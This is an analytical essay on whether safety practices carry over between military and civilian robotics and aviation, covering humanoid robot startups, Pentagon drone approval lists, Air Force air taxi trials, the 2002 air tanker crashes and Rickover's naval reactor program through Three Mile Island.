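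Foundation, a San Francisco startup, openly wants to build humanoid soldiers. *These Robot Soldiers Are Getting Downright Terrifying* (Tangermann, 2026) collects three arguments that its chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, has made in interviews. Pathak says an army could send humanoids into a building to reach a particular target instead of bombing the building. He argues that a robot that enters first must be "deadly," because enemies won't reveal themselves to a harmless one. He also claims that the United States would prevent many wars if it could demonstrate 100,000 working robots.

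The first argument has some force. A bomb kills everyone in the room, while a robot could in principle spare a family sheltering next to a gunman. But the robot would have to tell them apart in smoke and confusion. Giuseppe Loianno, who runs a robotics laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks the technology is a decade or more behind market expectations. An army might also send robots into buildings it would never have bombed, which could put more civilians at risk.

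The second argument underrates unarmed robots. One reason to send a machine in first is that the army can accept losing it. An unarmed robot can map the rooms if the enemy ignores it, and enemies who shoot it give away their position. Deterrence is a more serious argument, but it depends on the enemy being unable to build a similar force. The Chinese company Unitree sold more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025, while no American company had mass-produced them by August 2026.

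### Foundation's contracts and claims

Foundation first pitched its robots for factories and warehouses, then turned toward defense in 2025. At least two employees quit over the change, according to a former colleague quoted in Focal News' *SoMa Robotics Startup Pivots from Factories to Battlefields*. The company is therefore a good case for studying whether practices carry over between civilian and military robot design.

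Foundation's military business is smaller than the headlines suggest. In April 2026 a Fox Business anchor announced that Foundation had just won a $24 million Pentagon contract. Federal records show no such contract. Foundation's subsidiary, Boardwalk Robotics, holds four contracts worth $3.22 million in total. The Next Web's *A startup with a bankrupt fintech CEO and a president’s son* describes the $24 million as a collection of agreements, some of which Foundation acquired when it bought Boardwalk. The agreements include research on humanoids that breach buildings. They also include a status that makes Foundation an approved military vendor, which is not itself an order.

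Foundation also said in February 2026 that it had sent two robots to Ukraine for testing. A journalist who traveled with the team said the robots never crossed the border, and Ukraine's Brave1 hub confirmed that no demonstration took place. Foundation's cofounder Mike LeBlanc later wrote that he hadn't meant to suggest there had been a demonstration. A factory manager who believed the original claim might have wrongly concluded that the robot had withstood conditions in Ukraine.

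Foundation's robots are at an early stage. The current model, the Phantom MK-1, isn't waterproof and has too little battery life for long deployments, according to eWeek's *Trump-Linked Startup Tests Humanoid Robots for Future Military Missions*. During a visit in July, it failed to finish loading mortar shells in 15 minutes. eWeek puts its maximum load at 44 pounds. Tangermann gives 80 pounds for the company's robots, but that figure may be for a planned successor with about twice the strength.

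Pathak told Semafor that he wanted to "validate this year and scale next year." Foundation had built about ten robots by September 2026 and planned to make 5,000 in 2027. A fault that appears in one robot in a hundred would probably not show up among ten but would affect about 50 of the 5,000.

Semafor reports that Foundation aims for front-line deployments where civilians are out of reach. But *Eric Trump's Robot Soldier Startup Fails to Pay Employees* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the company has also been in talks with the Department of Homeland Security about patrolling the border with Mexico. A border patrol robot would meet families with children, so the safety assumption that civilians are out of reach would no longer hold. If Foundation sold the same design for both jobs, it would need new evidence about how the robot behaves around people who don't understand its commands or who run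 away from it.

Public accounts of Foundation don't show whether it uses the same safety process for factory and military use. They describe what the company hopes its robots will do, but include no failure rate, stopping distance or mention of an outside testing laboratory.

### Robot dogs and humanoids at an Air Force depot

The Air Force repairs large aircraft at the Warner Robins Air Logistics Complex in Georgia. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that Asylon Robotics, a Pennsylvania company, is testing a network of robots there to speed up inspections. Its DroneDog, a Boston Dynamics Spot fitted with Asylon's security equipment, walks the floor with a camera while drones photograph the upper surfaces of the aircraft.

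On December 1, 2026, the Air Force awarded Asylon $1,999,698 to add Digit, a humanoid from Agility Robotics, to this fleet. The money pays for 18 months of work on software that assigns jobs to robots and is meant to let one person supervise at least five. Nexithon Technologies' *The Air Force Bought a Dispatcher, Not a Humanoid* (2026) argues that the Air Force is mainly paying for the software. The companies haven't said which inspections Digit will perform, when it will start, or which version of the robot they will use.

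Digit has more civilian experience than most humanoids. Agility reports more than 65,000 hours of operation for customers such as the logistics company GXO and a Toyota plant in Canada. At the depot, experience from civilian work may therefore carry over to military work. If Agility shared its count of falls, the Air Force could learn a good deal about how often Digit falls on a warehouse floor, but less about how it moves under a wing, among hoses and kneeling mechanics.

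The supervision target creates a hazard of its own. Suppose each of five robots needs help 10% of the time, independently of the others. Whenever one robot needs help, the chance that at least one of the other four needs it too is

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%

A robot must therefore be able to wait safely for the operator. This is simple for a drone on its landing pad, but a humanoid has to keep its balance and may be holding something.

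The Air Force's call for proposals, reproduced in HigherGov's *Humanoid Robotic Fleet Management*, names no safety standard. The Air Force asks companies to measure how much the software improves performance, refine its robustness, and turn a successful system into a commercial product for manufacturing and logistics. Software that the Air Force judged mainly on performance could therefore end up assigning robots in civilian factories, though a later civilian buyer could still demand more tests. Agility and Asylon have not made clear whether Digit will go through one safety process for both the depot and the warehouses where it works, or two.

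In the same round, the Air Force offered up to $2 million per award for a system to make humanoid falls safer, according to a copy of the call on the grant-listing website Granted AI. The system must detect an impending fall, soften the impact and help the robot recover. Successful companies should then fit it to humanoids already on the market. No international standard in force yet covers humanoid falls, so the Air Force may pay for protection that civilian buyers have not demanded.

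Foundation's planned Phantom MK-2 will weigh 200 pounds. If its center of mass dropped 0.8 meters in a fall, it would release about 710 joules, as much as a 16-pound bowling ball dropped from 10 meters. The call mentions the safety of nearby staff, but it lists impact reduction, recovery time and robustness as the results for companies to measure, and these mostly concern the robot. A robot that throws out an arm to protect its head could strike the person beside it. To make the system safe for people too, the developers would have to put a test dummy next to the robot and measure the force on it.

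### The Army's humanoid competition

The US Army received 103 proposals for its 2026 humanoid technology competition, xTechHumanoid, and chose five winners in September, according to TechSpot's *US Army backs humanoid robot with ballistic protection for future battlefield missions* (2026). Only one winner was a complete robot. The other four were two power systems, touch sensors for fingertips, and software, all of which could also be used in a warehouse humanoid.

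The complete robot, Alex, comes from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, a nonprofit that has also been Boardwalk's research partner. Alex has 29 joints and ballistic armor. Its motors yield when something pushes on the limbs, as the leg motors in Army-funded robot dogs do. A civilian version would be better off without the armor, because armor adds weight and a heavier robot hits harder when it falls.

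TechSpot says military leaders and technical experts judged the entries but mentions no safety criterion. The Army's chief technology officer, Alex Miller, said the program lets the Army fast-track promising technology without "falling victim to years-long studies." That is reasonable for a fingertip sensor, since a bad one mostly causes dropped objects, but a new battery should be studied for longer because a fault can start a fire in a barracks or warehouse.

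### Trucks, simulators and camera drones

Some companies' civilian and military vehicles share software but look nothing alike. In December 2022 Kodiak, which develops driverless trucks, announced a US Army contract worth about $50 million to adapt its driving software to military vehicles. If a fault in the shared code caused a crash on a Texas highway, Kodiak would have to report it to NHTSA, but the reporting rule wouldn't cover a crash caused by the same fault on a closed Army range. Outsiders would hear about only the highway crash, even if the same team fixed both vehicles.

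Simulation companies could spread a testing norm more directly than robot makers can. Applied Intuition sells software that lets carmakers test automated driving in virtual traffic, and it sells similar tools to the Pentagon. Each simulator includes assumptions, such as how much a camera sees in heavy rain. If the simulated rain is too light, vehicles in both markets will pass tests they should fail. But a correction that one customer pays for can also help the other, and the Pentagon has good reason to pay for simulating mud, dust and failing sensors.

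Skydio, an American maker of camera drones, left the consumer market in August 2023 to focus on businesses and governments. It sells its X10 drone to police forces and utilities, and a version called the X10D to armed forces. Hobbyists are now less exposed to the effects of Skydio's military business, but they also lost a drone that was unusually good at avoiding obstacles, including people. Those effects are now more likely to reach people who didn't choose to use a drone, such as pedestrians beneath a police X10.

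### Do civilian startups have the same disputes?

If defense money makes robot companies careless, companies without it should have fewer safety disputes. Figure, a California humanoid maker, is a useful test because its named customers, including BMW, are civilian. Its former head of product safety, Robert Gruendel, sued it in November 2025, and the case has not gone to trial. He alleges that Figure fired him after he warned executives that its robots were "powerful enough to fracture a human skull." Modern Robotics' *Leader spotlight* (2026) reports that Figure attributed the firing to poor performance and promised to discredit his claims in court.

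In both Gruendel's complaint and Jacob Miller's against Shield AI, an employee with a safety role says the company punished him for raising an alarm. Both companies had investors with very high expectations. Figure's valuation was $39 billion in September 2025, about three times Shield AI's in March 2026. Its founder, Brett Adcock, hopes to have robots doing hours of chores in unfamiliar homes by about May 2027, but says Figure would not sell them to consumers until they had proved safe. In September 2026 Figure's robots completed 237 of 420 household trials, or 56%, but no outside body has tested them in homes.

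The facts are firmer in cases from the self-driving car industry. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and the NTSB later blamed the crash partly on the company's inadequate safety culture. In 2023 a car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Cruise left the dragging out of a report to NHTSA and later admitted filing a false report.

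| Company | Main market | Dispute | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield AI | Military | Employee alleges retaliation and altered accident data | Company denies it; no ruling known |
| Figure | Civilian | Safety head alleges he was fired for his warnings | Company denies it; no trial yet |
| Wisk Aero | Civilian, owned by Boeing | Manager alleges skipped software tests and retaliation | Allegation in a lawsuit |
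| Cruise | Civilian, owned by General Motors | False crash report | Company admitted it |

LeBlanc sued Foundation in December 2026, alleging that Pathak fired him for questioning missed payroll and a $4.6 million company loan for Pathak's house, according to Focal News' *Foundation Cofounder Sues SoMa Robotics Startup, Alleging Fraud and Unpaid Wages*. The lawsuit isn't about unsafe robots, so it shouldn't be counted as a safety dispute. But if LeBlanc is right, Foundation's managers react badly to unwelcome news, which is a warning sign for safety too.

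These few lawsuits show that a robot company can mishandle safety warnings or hide a failure without having a military customer. They can't show whether military money makes such behavior more likely, because nobody has counted how many civilian and defense companies had no such dispute. If 5% of civilian robot makers and 10% of defense ones faced a serious safety complaint, a researcher would need records from about 435 companies of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance.

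Venture capital doesn't explain every case either. Wisk and Cruise belonged to large, established manufacturers, though Cruise had also raised money from outside investors. Like the startups, they were racing to be early in a new market. Uber is also an imperfect civilian example, because some of its engineers had worked on military projects. In 2015 it hired dozens of people from the Carnegie Mellon center that had built Crusher, the Army's autonomous vehicle.

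A better comparison would follow one company before and after its first large defense contract. Agility could be a good case because its Digit robot had a long civilian record before the depot award. If Agility began releasing control software with less outside review while warehouse rivals without military customers did not, the defense work would be a plausible cause. Outsiders could check this only if Agility published its review practices and falls per thousand hours. Its warehouse customers could ask for both now.

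## When does military approval stand in for civilian approval?

In the United States, a military decision can let a company sell a foreign-made drone to civilians, fly an air taxi on government missions years before the civil regulator certifies it, or put a retired military aircraft to civilian work. In these cases, the armed forces don't check whether the machine is safe for its civilian job, because they don't need to know that. A civil authority usually still has to check, and people have died when each side assumed the other was checking.

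### Selling drones by way of the Blue List

Most electronic devices need authorization from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before anyone can import or sell them in the United States. On December 22, 2025, the FCC stopped authorizing new foreign-made drones and critical drone components after a group of federal agencies judged them a threat to national security. Models it had already authorized could stay on sale.

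On January 7, 2026, the FCC exempted everything on the Blue List, which the Pentagon keeps for its own purchases, because the Pentagon had determined that these products posed no unacceptable risk to security. The exemption was due to end on January 1, 2027, but after the Pentagon sent a new determination in July, the FCC (2026) extended it to January 1, 2028. Drones that count as American under federal purchasing rules have the same exemption. For most of them, that means they are assembled in the US and domestic parts make up more than 65% of the cost.

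Other makers can ask the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security for a "conditional approval." By late July, 17 drones had one (McNabb, 2026, *New FCC Language Reveals Next Phase of Trusted Drone Policy*). These approvals no longer have an end date and last as long as the maker keeps to its plan for moving production to the United States and passes updated vetting. Inside Unmanned Systems' *The FCC's New Role at the Center of the U.S. Drone Market* lists the Verge Aero X1, a drone for light shows, among the first four products approved. If an X1 fell on a spectator, the accident would not breach Verge Aero's production plan, and the FAA would have to deal with it under its own rules.

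### What gets a drone onto the list

The Defense Contract Management Agency took over the Blue List in December 2025, after Hegseth called for its expansion in his memo on small drones. In *The Blue UAS Shift* (Inside Unmanned Systems), Colonel Dustin Thomas, whose unit runs the list, said its main security concerns are foreign ownership or influence, basic cybersecurity, and the supply chain. Assessors also take the drone apart to confirm what is inside.

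A maker can now pay an outside assessor to do much of this work. According to *DCMA accelerates Blue List process* (Kaneshiro, 2026), the maker submits a checklist, the assessor evaluates the company and its product against the annual defense authorization act, and the agency may add the product to the Blue List based on the assessor's report. The act's drone provisions concern where parts come from, and Kaneshiro mentions no test flight.

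Pentagon staff and other officials have flown some of the listed drones. The DIU (2025), the Pentagon innovation unit that created the list, said the drones on it had passed "security and performance assessments." In one selection round, the DIU also considered the drones' flight performance and the opinions of users who had tried them. But a soldier who tries a drone for an afternoon mostly learns whether it is useful, and it takes much longer to find out how often its motors fail.

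DroneXL's *Blue UAS Cleared List*, a buyer's guide, warns that a listing is neither an FAA approval nor evidence of airworthiness. It adds that listed drones can contain Chinese motors, batteries and speed controllers, because the original rules did not name those parts as critical. A safety engineer would find this omission strange, since those parts are among the most likely to cause a crash.

Blue List assessors look for hidden radio links and foreign owners, so they could admit a less reliable drone and leave out a more reliable one without making a mistake. For example, a drone made in Ohio from approved parts could join the list even if its motor controller failed once in 100 flight hours, while a drone made abroad that failed once in 10,000 hours and carried a parachute might not.

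The military itself used to treat safe flight as a separate question. According to a briefing from NAVAIR, the Navy's aviation command, Navy and Marine Corps drones of any size needed a flight clearance as proof of airworthiness, regardless of where the Navy bought them. The briefing predates Hegseth's order to exempt small drones from such requirements. If the Navy has fully carried out that order, a small drone can now go from an assessor to a Marine unit or a police department without anyone reviewing its airworthiness.

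The exemption doesn't remove a safety test for civilian drones. Most small commercial drones never needed an airworthiness approval, and in a January fact sheet the FCC (2026) described its restrictions as "independent" of the FAA's rules. The exemption affects civilians through what buyers can get and what they believe. DroneXL reports that federal and state grant programs increasingly require or prefer listed drones, so the list largely determines which drones many police and fire departments can afford. Skydio put its full lineup on the list in July 2026. Thomas wants users to feel confident that a listed product "is vetted and ready to be purchased," and a fire chief could easily read that as a statement about safety.

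In May 2025 a DIU spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2025) that the list was "never intended to become the only method" of verifying that makers followed the component rules. Seven months later the FCC made the list one of the few ways for a new foreign drone to enter the civilian market.

The checks have some safety value. A cybersecurity review may find a weakness before a stranger uses it to take control of a drone and fly it into someone. A listing also applies to one exact configuration, so a new radio or payload takes the drone off the list until an assessor has reviewed the change. Civil aviation authorities require the same control of design changes for airliners, but most makers of small drones have never had to practice it.

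### The same route for ground robots

The FCC's July 2026 ban on new foreign-made humanoids and robot dogs also covers other mobile robots. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) summarizes the definition as a networked robot over 4.4 pounds that senses its surroundings and can find its own way at least part of the time. The ban excludes fixed industrial arms, medical devices and cars, among other things. Only the Pentagon can grant conditional approval for covered robots, according to the law firm Steptoe.

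The Pentagon's decision matters more for humanoids than for drones. A drone that passes the security check still has to obey the FAA's flight rules, while humanoids have no comparable safety regulator. For a new foreign-made humanoid, a security finding from the Pentagon and an ordinary radio authorization may be the only federal approvals its maker needs, and neither covers the danger of the robot falling over.

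The restrictions could also slow safety improvements. Robots that the FCC authorized earlier can stay on sale, but a changed version needs a new authorization, which foreign-made robots generally can't get. Makers may issue software and firmware updates until at least January 1, 2029, but changing hardware is harder. The FCC first let a maker modify the hardware of an already authorized robot in October 2026, and this took a special waiver, the law firm Wiley reported in *Covered List Roundup*. A company that discovers its robot dog needs a stronger brake might have to ask for a waiver too.

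### Air taxis under Air Force approval

Through its Agility Prime program, started in 2020, the Air Force paid makers of electric air taxis to fly for it while they were still seeking civil certification. These aircraft take off vertically like helicopters and cruise on wings. Joby Aviation, a California company, received the first Air Force airworthiness approval for such an aircraft in December 2020. Joby delivered one to Edwards Air Force Base in September 2023, under a contract worth up to $131 million. Beta Technologies flew its Alia aircraft from New York State to a base in Florida that autumn, and the Air Force tested it there in supply and rescue exercises.

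The Air Force could do this because its power to approve its own aircraft extends to contractors' aircraft on government missions. Its engineers had to decide whether a particular prototype could fly a planned set of tests, not whether it could carry paying passengers over Los Angeles ten times a day for years. The tests had fixed limits on things like speed and weight, and the risk had to be one the service would accept.

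Besides flying with military approval, Joby flew prototypes under experimental certificates from the FAA, which don't allow a company to carry people or cargo for money. Agility Prime added a paying customer with real work for the aircraft. The flights produced data on range, noise, charging, maintenance, and how quickly pilots learned to handle the aircraft. In 2023, four Air Force pilots flew Joby's aircraft by remote control from the ground.

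The FAA does not appear to have accepted any of these flights as proof that a design meets a civil requirement. The Air Force and the FAA agreed in 2024 to share data, which helps the FAA's engineers understand an unfamiliar kind of machine, but a test that counts toward a certificate has to follow a set procedure:

1. The maker and the FAA agree on the requirement and on how the maker will show that it is met.
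2. The FAA approves the test plan.
3. Inspectors confirm that the aircraft or part matches the design the maker wants to certify.
4. The maker runs the test, with the FAA or someone it has authorized watching.

Most of the Agility Prime aircraft would fail at the third step because they were prototypes, and their makers kept changing them. A wing that has held up for 500 hours in Air Force service is some evidence about the next wing, but if the maker has since thinned a spar to save 10 pounds, the passenger aircraft will have a different wing from the one that flew those hours.

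Early flying can help a maker fix a design before formal tests, even when the flights don't count toward a certificate. In February 2022, an uncrewed Joby prototype lost a propeller blade during a high-speed test in a remote part of California and crashed. Nobody was hurt, and Joby learned about the problem years before it planned to carry passengers. This was Joby's own test, not an Air Force mission, but more flying of any kind makes such discoveries more likely.

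Agility Prime did not lead to quick civil certification. The FAA published its final airworthiness criteria for Joby's design in March 2024 and for the design of its rival Archer, another Agility Prime contractor, in May. At the end of 2025, five years after Joby's Air Force approval, Joby, Archer and Beta all still lacked certificates for their air taxis. Joby had begun ground tests on the first aircraft it built for FAA pilots to fly in tests that count toward certification. The delay is fairly reassuring for anyone who worries that military approval softens civil certification, since the FAA let the Air Force take its own risks but still did its own review.

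### Retired military aircraft and the crashes of 2002

A much older rule gives military acceptance legal weight. The FAA can issue a "restricted" certificate for a type of aircraft that a manufacturer built to military requirements, that a US armed force accepted, and that somebody later modified for a special purpose such as crop spraying or firefighting. The applicant has to show that nothing about the aircraft makes it unsafe within the limits of that purpose, instead of showing that the design meets the full civil standards. The operator generally can't carry passengers for hire or fly over densely populated areas.

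The Forest Service relied for decades on companies that flew former military aircraft. On June 17, 2002, a C-130A transport built in 1957 was dropping retardant on a fire near Walker, California, when its wings came off, killing all three crew members. On July 18, a Privateer, a patrol bomber from the Second World War, lost its left wing over a fire near Estes Park, Colorado, killing its two pilots. The same Wyoming company operated both aircraft.

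The NTSB traced both accidents to fatigue, the slow growth of cracks under repeated loads. The C-130A had a crack about 12 inches long in the lower skin of its right wing. The crack was under a reinforcing plate that the manufacturer had installed, so a mechanic could not have seen it from outside. The investigators found the operator's maintenance procedures inadequate to detect such cracks.

The armed forces had accepted these designs for other work. A transport spends most of its life in level cruise, while an air tanker dives into rough air above a fire, drops several tons in seconds, and pulls up. For many metal parts, the number of load cycles before failure, *N*, falls steeply as the stress *S* rises:

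*N*₂ / *N*₁ = (*S*₁ / *S*₂)^*m*

With *m* = 4, a plausible value for illustration, stresses that are 30% higher cut the wing's life to 1/1.3⁴, or about 35%, of what it would have been. A wing that would have lasted 20,000 hours on transport flights would last about 7,000 on firefighting flights. The military record was accurate for transport flights, but mechanics following an inspection schedule based on it would have looked for cracks far too late.

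Nobody had clearly taken responsibility for correcting for this. The FAA had certified the aircraft, but it considered firefighting flights for the government to be public missions, mostly outside its oversight. The Forest Service and the Interior Department, which hired the planes, relied heavily on the FAA's certificates and the operators' maintenance. The manufacturers had built the planes for the armed forces and had no part in firefighting. An independent panel that the land agencies commissioned criticized the FAA in December 2002 for leaving the continued airworthiness of converted military aircraft to others.

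The NTSB put most of the responsibility on the agencies that hired the planes. In April 2004 it told them that no effective system existed to keep the tankers airworthy. It recommended maintenance and inspection programs based on the actual loads of firefighting, and staff with enough engineering knowledge to evaluate those programs. The following month, the agencies canceled their contracts for 33 large air tankers. Some of the tankers returned to work after engineers reviewed their condition and history.

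The rule is weak because the military accepts an aircraft only once, while fatigue, new uses and new owners keep changing the risk. Blaming the military for these deaths would be unfair, because the Air Force had retired its C-130As and never claimed they were fit to fight fires into their fifth decade.

The FAA has used the same rule for drones. In July 2013, it gave restricted certificates to two small surveillance drones, the ScanEagle and the Puma, and said the military's earlier acceptance of the designs had made this possible. These were the first drone certificates to allow commercial work. That September, an oil company flew a ScanEagle from a ship off Alaska to watch for ice and whales.

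Relying on the military approval was sensible in this case. The armed forces had flown ScanEagles for hundreds of thousands of hours, often from ships, so the civilian work was similar to what the drones had already done. Almost nobody lived or worked under the flights, so if a drone failed, the owner would probably lose only the drone.

### What Part 108 would ask of makers

Part 108, the FAA's proposed rule for long-range civilian drones, would have the maker declare that its own drone meets industry standards. The FAA could ask for the evidence, inspect the company, and withdraw its acceptance of the declaration, but it would not follow each test as it does for an air taxi. The proposal covers drones of up to 1,320 pounds, about as heavy as a small two-seat airplane.

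The final rule has not appeared, and the White House could still change it. Ryan notes that GAO has found gaps in the FAA's plans for communication and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft, so even a drone that meets every standard could fly in a system that isn't ready for it.

The FAA has tried declarations before. Since 2004, it has let makers of light-sport aircraft, simple planes for recreational flying, declare that their designs meet industry standards. When FAA staff visited a sample of these companies a few years later, most could not fully show that their aircraft met the standards they had signed for. The standards can also be wrong. In April 2009, the NTSB urged the FAA to ground the Zodiac CH-601XL, a two-seater sold both ready-made under these rules and as a kit, after six broke up in flight over three years, killing ten people. The investigators suspected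 flutter, a vibration that can tear a wing apart, and thought the industry standard did too little to prevent it.

So civilian self-declaration can fail in much the same way as military acceptance did in 2002, when wings came off aircraft that had the right paperwork. Part 108 has one clear advantage over the restricted certificate, because the company that signs the declaration would also have to track and correct safety problems in service. Operators would then have someone to contact when a crack appears. But that protection could end if the company closes, and many drone makers are startups that may not exist in five years. A city that buys 50 delivery drones from one of them should ask who will hold the design data if it closes.

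Military flying could help a maker prepare its declaration. A company whose drone has flown 2,000 hours for the Army should know where its design is weak, and it may have the maintenance records that many young companies lack. But the company should not be able to submit those hours in place of the civil tests unless the software, the parts and the kind of flying are the same.

### Is early flight experience worth the risk?

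The best argument for letting the military go first is that someone has to fly a new kind of aircraft before it has a service record. If regulators required that record before allowing any flights, the aircraft could never build one. Armed forces have empty ranges, trained pilots, rescue crews, and missions for which an unproven machine may be worth the risk. A propeller that comes off over a desert endangers far fewer people than one that comes off over a suburb. The makers also earn money from the work, and a company with some income is under less pressure to rush its civil tests.

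However, whenever a military approval stands in for a civilian one, responsibility for safety can lapse. The military stops monitoring the aircraft once it sells them or finishes the tests. The civil authority may assume that the hard questions are settled, and the buyer may not know what was checked. The tanker crews of 2002 were flying for agencies that had a certificate on file for each aircraft but too few engineers to judge how much assurance it gave.

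How much weight each argument deserves depends on whether a civil authority still makes its own decision afterward. The FAA does so for air taxis, so the early military flights benefit future passengers with almost no downside, provided the military crews understand the risks they are taking. For restricted certificates, the FAA only partly makes its own decision, and the outcome depends on how closely the civilian job resembles the military one. For example, a drone that has patrolled over the sea for the Navy is a good candidate for counting whales, but not for inspecting rooftops in Chicago.

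The new arrangement for ground robots is the most worrying of these, even though it is about security and is not known to have harmed anyone. The Pentagon will decide which new foreign-made humanoids Americans can buy, and no civil authority will check whether they are safe to use at home. The government could close that gap without involving the military by requiring the same fall and contact tests for every humanoid, wherever it was made.

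## What crossed over from earlier military technologies?

Military machines, or the people who could build them, reached civilian industry much more readily than military safety practices did. Power companies adopted the Navy's reactor design but not most of the Navy's training and inspection practices. Officials at the Pentagon's robot races could stop any vehicle by remote control, but the self-driving car companies that hired engineers from those races tested on public roads under their own rules. Army-funded research on remote surgery led to a hospital robot, but there were few safety practices in that research for hospitals to adopt.

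### A submarine reactor comes ashore

The US Navy paid to develop the pressurized-water reactor because it wanted submarines that could stay underwater for weeks. In this design, water under high pressure carries heat out of the reactor core without boiling. That heat turns a separate supply of water into steam, which drives a turbine. Hyman Rickover, the Navy engineer who ran the program for more than three decades, had a prototype producing power in the Idaho desert by May 1953.

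A budget cut turned a naval reactor design into a civilian project. In early 1953 the Eisenhower administration canceled a reactor for an aircraft carrier, but the president was willing to reconsider if the project served civilians instead. *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (Duncan, 1990), an official history sympathetic to Rickover, describes the dispute that followed at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then controlled American reactor work. Opponents on the AEC's staff said the design wasted scarce uranium-235 and that building a reactor for international prestige could distort the development of civilian reactors. They also expected Rickover to give industry very little say. The commissioners gave him the project anyway in June 1953 and confirmed the decision in July.

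The result was the Shippingport plant in Pennsylvania, which reached its full power of 60 megawatts in December 1957. Duquesne Light, the local utility, provided the site, built the turbine section and operated the plant. Rickover's engineers had favored a uranium alloy for the fuel, but samples of it were corroding in hot water. In April 1955 he switched much of the core to uranium dioxide, which is already oxidized and so can't corrode in the same way. Duncan reports that the civilian industry widely adopted this fuel.

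### How Rickover ran reactors

*Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN* (Rickover, 1979), given to Congress two months after the Three Mile Island accident, describes how Rickover chose and trained the Navy's reactor operators. Every operator trained for a year before joining a nuclear ship, first spending six months on theory and then learning to run a real reactor on land, including in simulated emergencies. Operators had to qualify again aboard their own ship, and the drills continued for as long as they served. Rickover interviewed every officer candidate himself. Anyone who used illegal drugs after joining the Navy permanently lost the right to operate a reactor.

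His staff and separate Navy boards inspected the crews, and he read the results. Each ship's commanding officer also had to write to him regularly about problems with the propulsion plant. When engineers learned something from one reactor, they changed the manuals for all the others.

The engineering was just as strict. Designers planned for the worst credible conditions instead of average ones, and they tried to build plants that could withstand expected disturbances without immediate action by an operator. Some of this caution came from the military purpose. A submarine has no power grid to fall back on, its crew lives close to the reactor, and the plant must survive the shock of nearby explosions. Rickover resisted pressure to reduce the radiation shielding, because removing 100 tons of it would make a typical submarine only 2% lighter but increase the crew's exposure tenfold.

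Rickover reported that naval reactors had run for more than 1,800 reactor-years without a reactor accident. But in the foreword to Duncan's book, a retired submarine officer describes Rickover's interviews as abusive and says he ruled by fear. This fits poorly with the IAEA group's later advice against punishing people for honest mistakes. To compensate, Rickover relied less on people volunteering bad news and more on inspectors who went looking for it.

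The clearest example was at Shippingport itself. In December 1957, with the turbine already up to speed, Rickover refused to let Duquesne connect the plant to the grid until the company accepted a government representative in the control room who could shut the reactor down. The AEC had been training Duquesne's operators for three years, and the company's chief executive resented the suggestion that it couldn't be trusted to run the plant safely. Duquesne's staff also feared that an outsider would shut the plant down without considering customers who needed electricity. The company gave in, and the arrangement lasted for the contract's full term of about 25 years. By 1979 the representatives had shut the plant down only twice, and a Duquesne executive conceded that the requirement had not been a heavy burden.

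Other utilities did not copy Rickover's methods. John McCone, who became the AEC's chairman in 1958, admired Rickover's work when he toured it that year, but thought the methods too elaborate and expensive for a civilian industry. Utilities could learn about them from the technical manuals and operating reports that Rickover's organization published, and from the school for reactor operators that the AEC opened at Shippingport in 1959. But nobody required utilities to adopt the year of training or the independent representative.

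### Did the Navy lock in the wrong reactor?

The economist Robin Cowan argues in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) that the Navy's early choice led light-water reactors, the family that includes the pressurized-water type, to dominate the market, although experts considered other designs better. The Navy had already spent heavily on light water when utilities began to buy reactors, and every plant they built widened light water's lead over other designs.

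A simple learning curve shows how this could happen. Suppose each doubling of the number of plants built cuts the cost of the next one by 20%. The cost of the *n*th plant is then

*C*(*n*) = *C*(1) × 0.8^(log₂ *n*)

If the first light-water plant costs 100 and the industry has built eight, the ninth costs about 49. A rival design that is 15% cheaper at every stage would cost 85 for its first plant and would not fall below 49 until its sixth. Each utility that needs one power station will therefore buy a light-water plant, unless somebody pays for the rival's first five, more expensive plants.

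Duncan's account supports part of this, since the AEC's staff gave a similar warning in 1953. Nuclear Engineering International also supports Cowan's view, and notes that gas-cooled reactors had seemed likely to dominate in the early years. But it is hard to establish that a design was better when few people built it. Britain built gas-cooled reactors for decades and then chose a pressurized-water design for the plant it finished in 1995. Light-water reactors may have been better after all, or engineers may by then have had so much more experience with them that Britain couldn't afford to keep developing gas-cooled reactors alone.

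Cowan's argument is about cost and market share, but a locked-in design also determines which hazards people have to manage. A compact water-cooled core needs a steady flow of water even after it shuts down, because radioactive decay initially produces heat equal to about 6% of full power. At Three Mile Island's second reactor, a commercial plant about 15 times as powerful as Shippingport, that was roughly 165 megawatts, so operators had far more heat to remove if something went wrong.

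### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island Unit 2 stopped. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The water level was rising in the pressurizer, the tank that controls the pressure in the cooling system, so the operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted, though little radiation escaped.

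President Carter appointed the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. It found that inadequate training had contributed significantly to the seriousness of the accident, even though the plant's training program met the federal standard and its candidates scored above the national average. Under that low standard, a candidate could fail the section on emergency procedures and still get a license if the average score was high enough. The training simulator could not reproduce what the operators saw on the morning of the accident, a rising water level with falling pressure.

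The reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, kept its training staff largely apart from its designers. In remarks quoted by MIT Technology Review, Kemeny recalled a witness from one manufacturer who was proudest of having banned engineers from teaching operators because people couldn't understand the engineers. In Rickover's program, the organization that designed the reactors also approved the training curriculum.

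The commission was even more critical of attitudes in the industry and at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the civilian regulator. After years without a public injury, people there had become convinced that the plants were safe enough and had stopped asking what could still go wrong. In Atomic Insights' *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, the shift supervisor at another plant, Davis-Besse in Ohio, recalls that operators then learned that a core meltdown wasn't possible.

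In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling. They noticed the open valve after about 20 minutes, and the reactor was running at only 9% power, so they had much less heat to remove. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote a memo urging the company to warn its customers, but it had not done so when the same thing happened at Three Mile Island 18 months later. If both reactors had been on submarines, a report on the first valve would have gone to Rickover, and his engineers would probably have changed the instructions for every crew.

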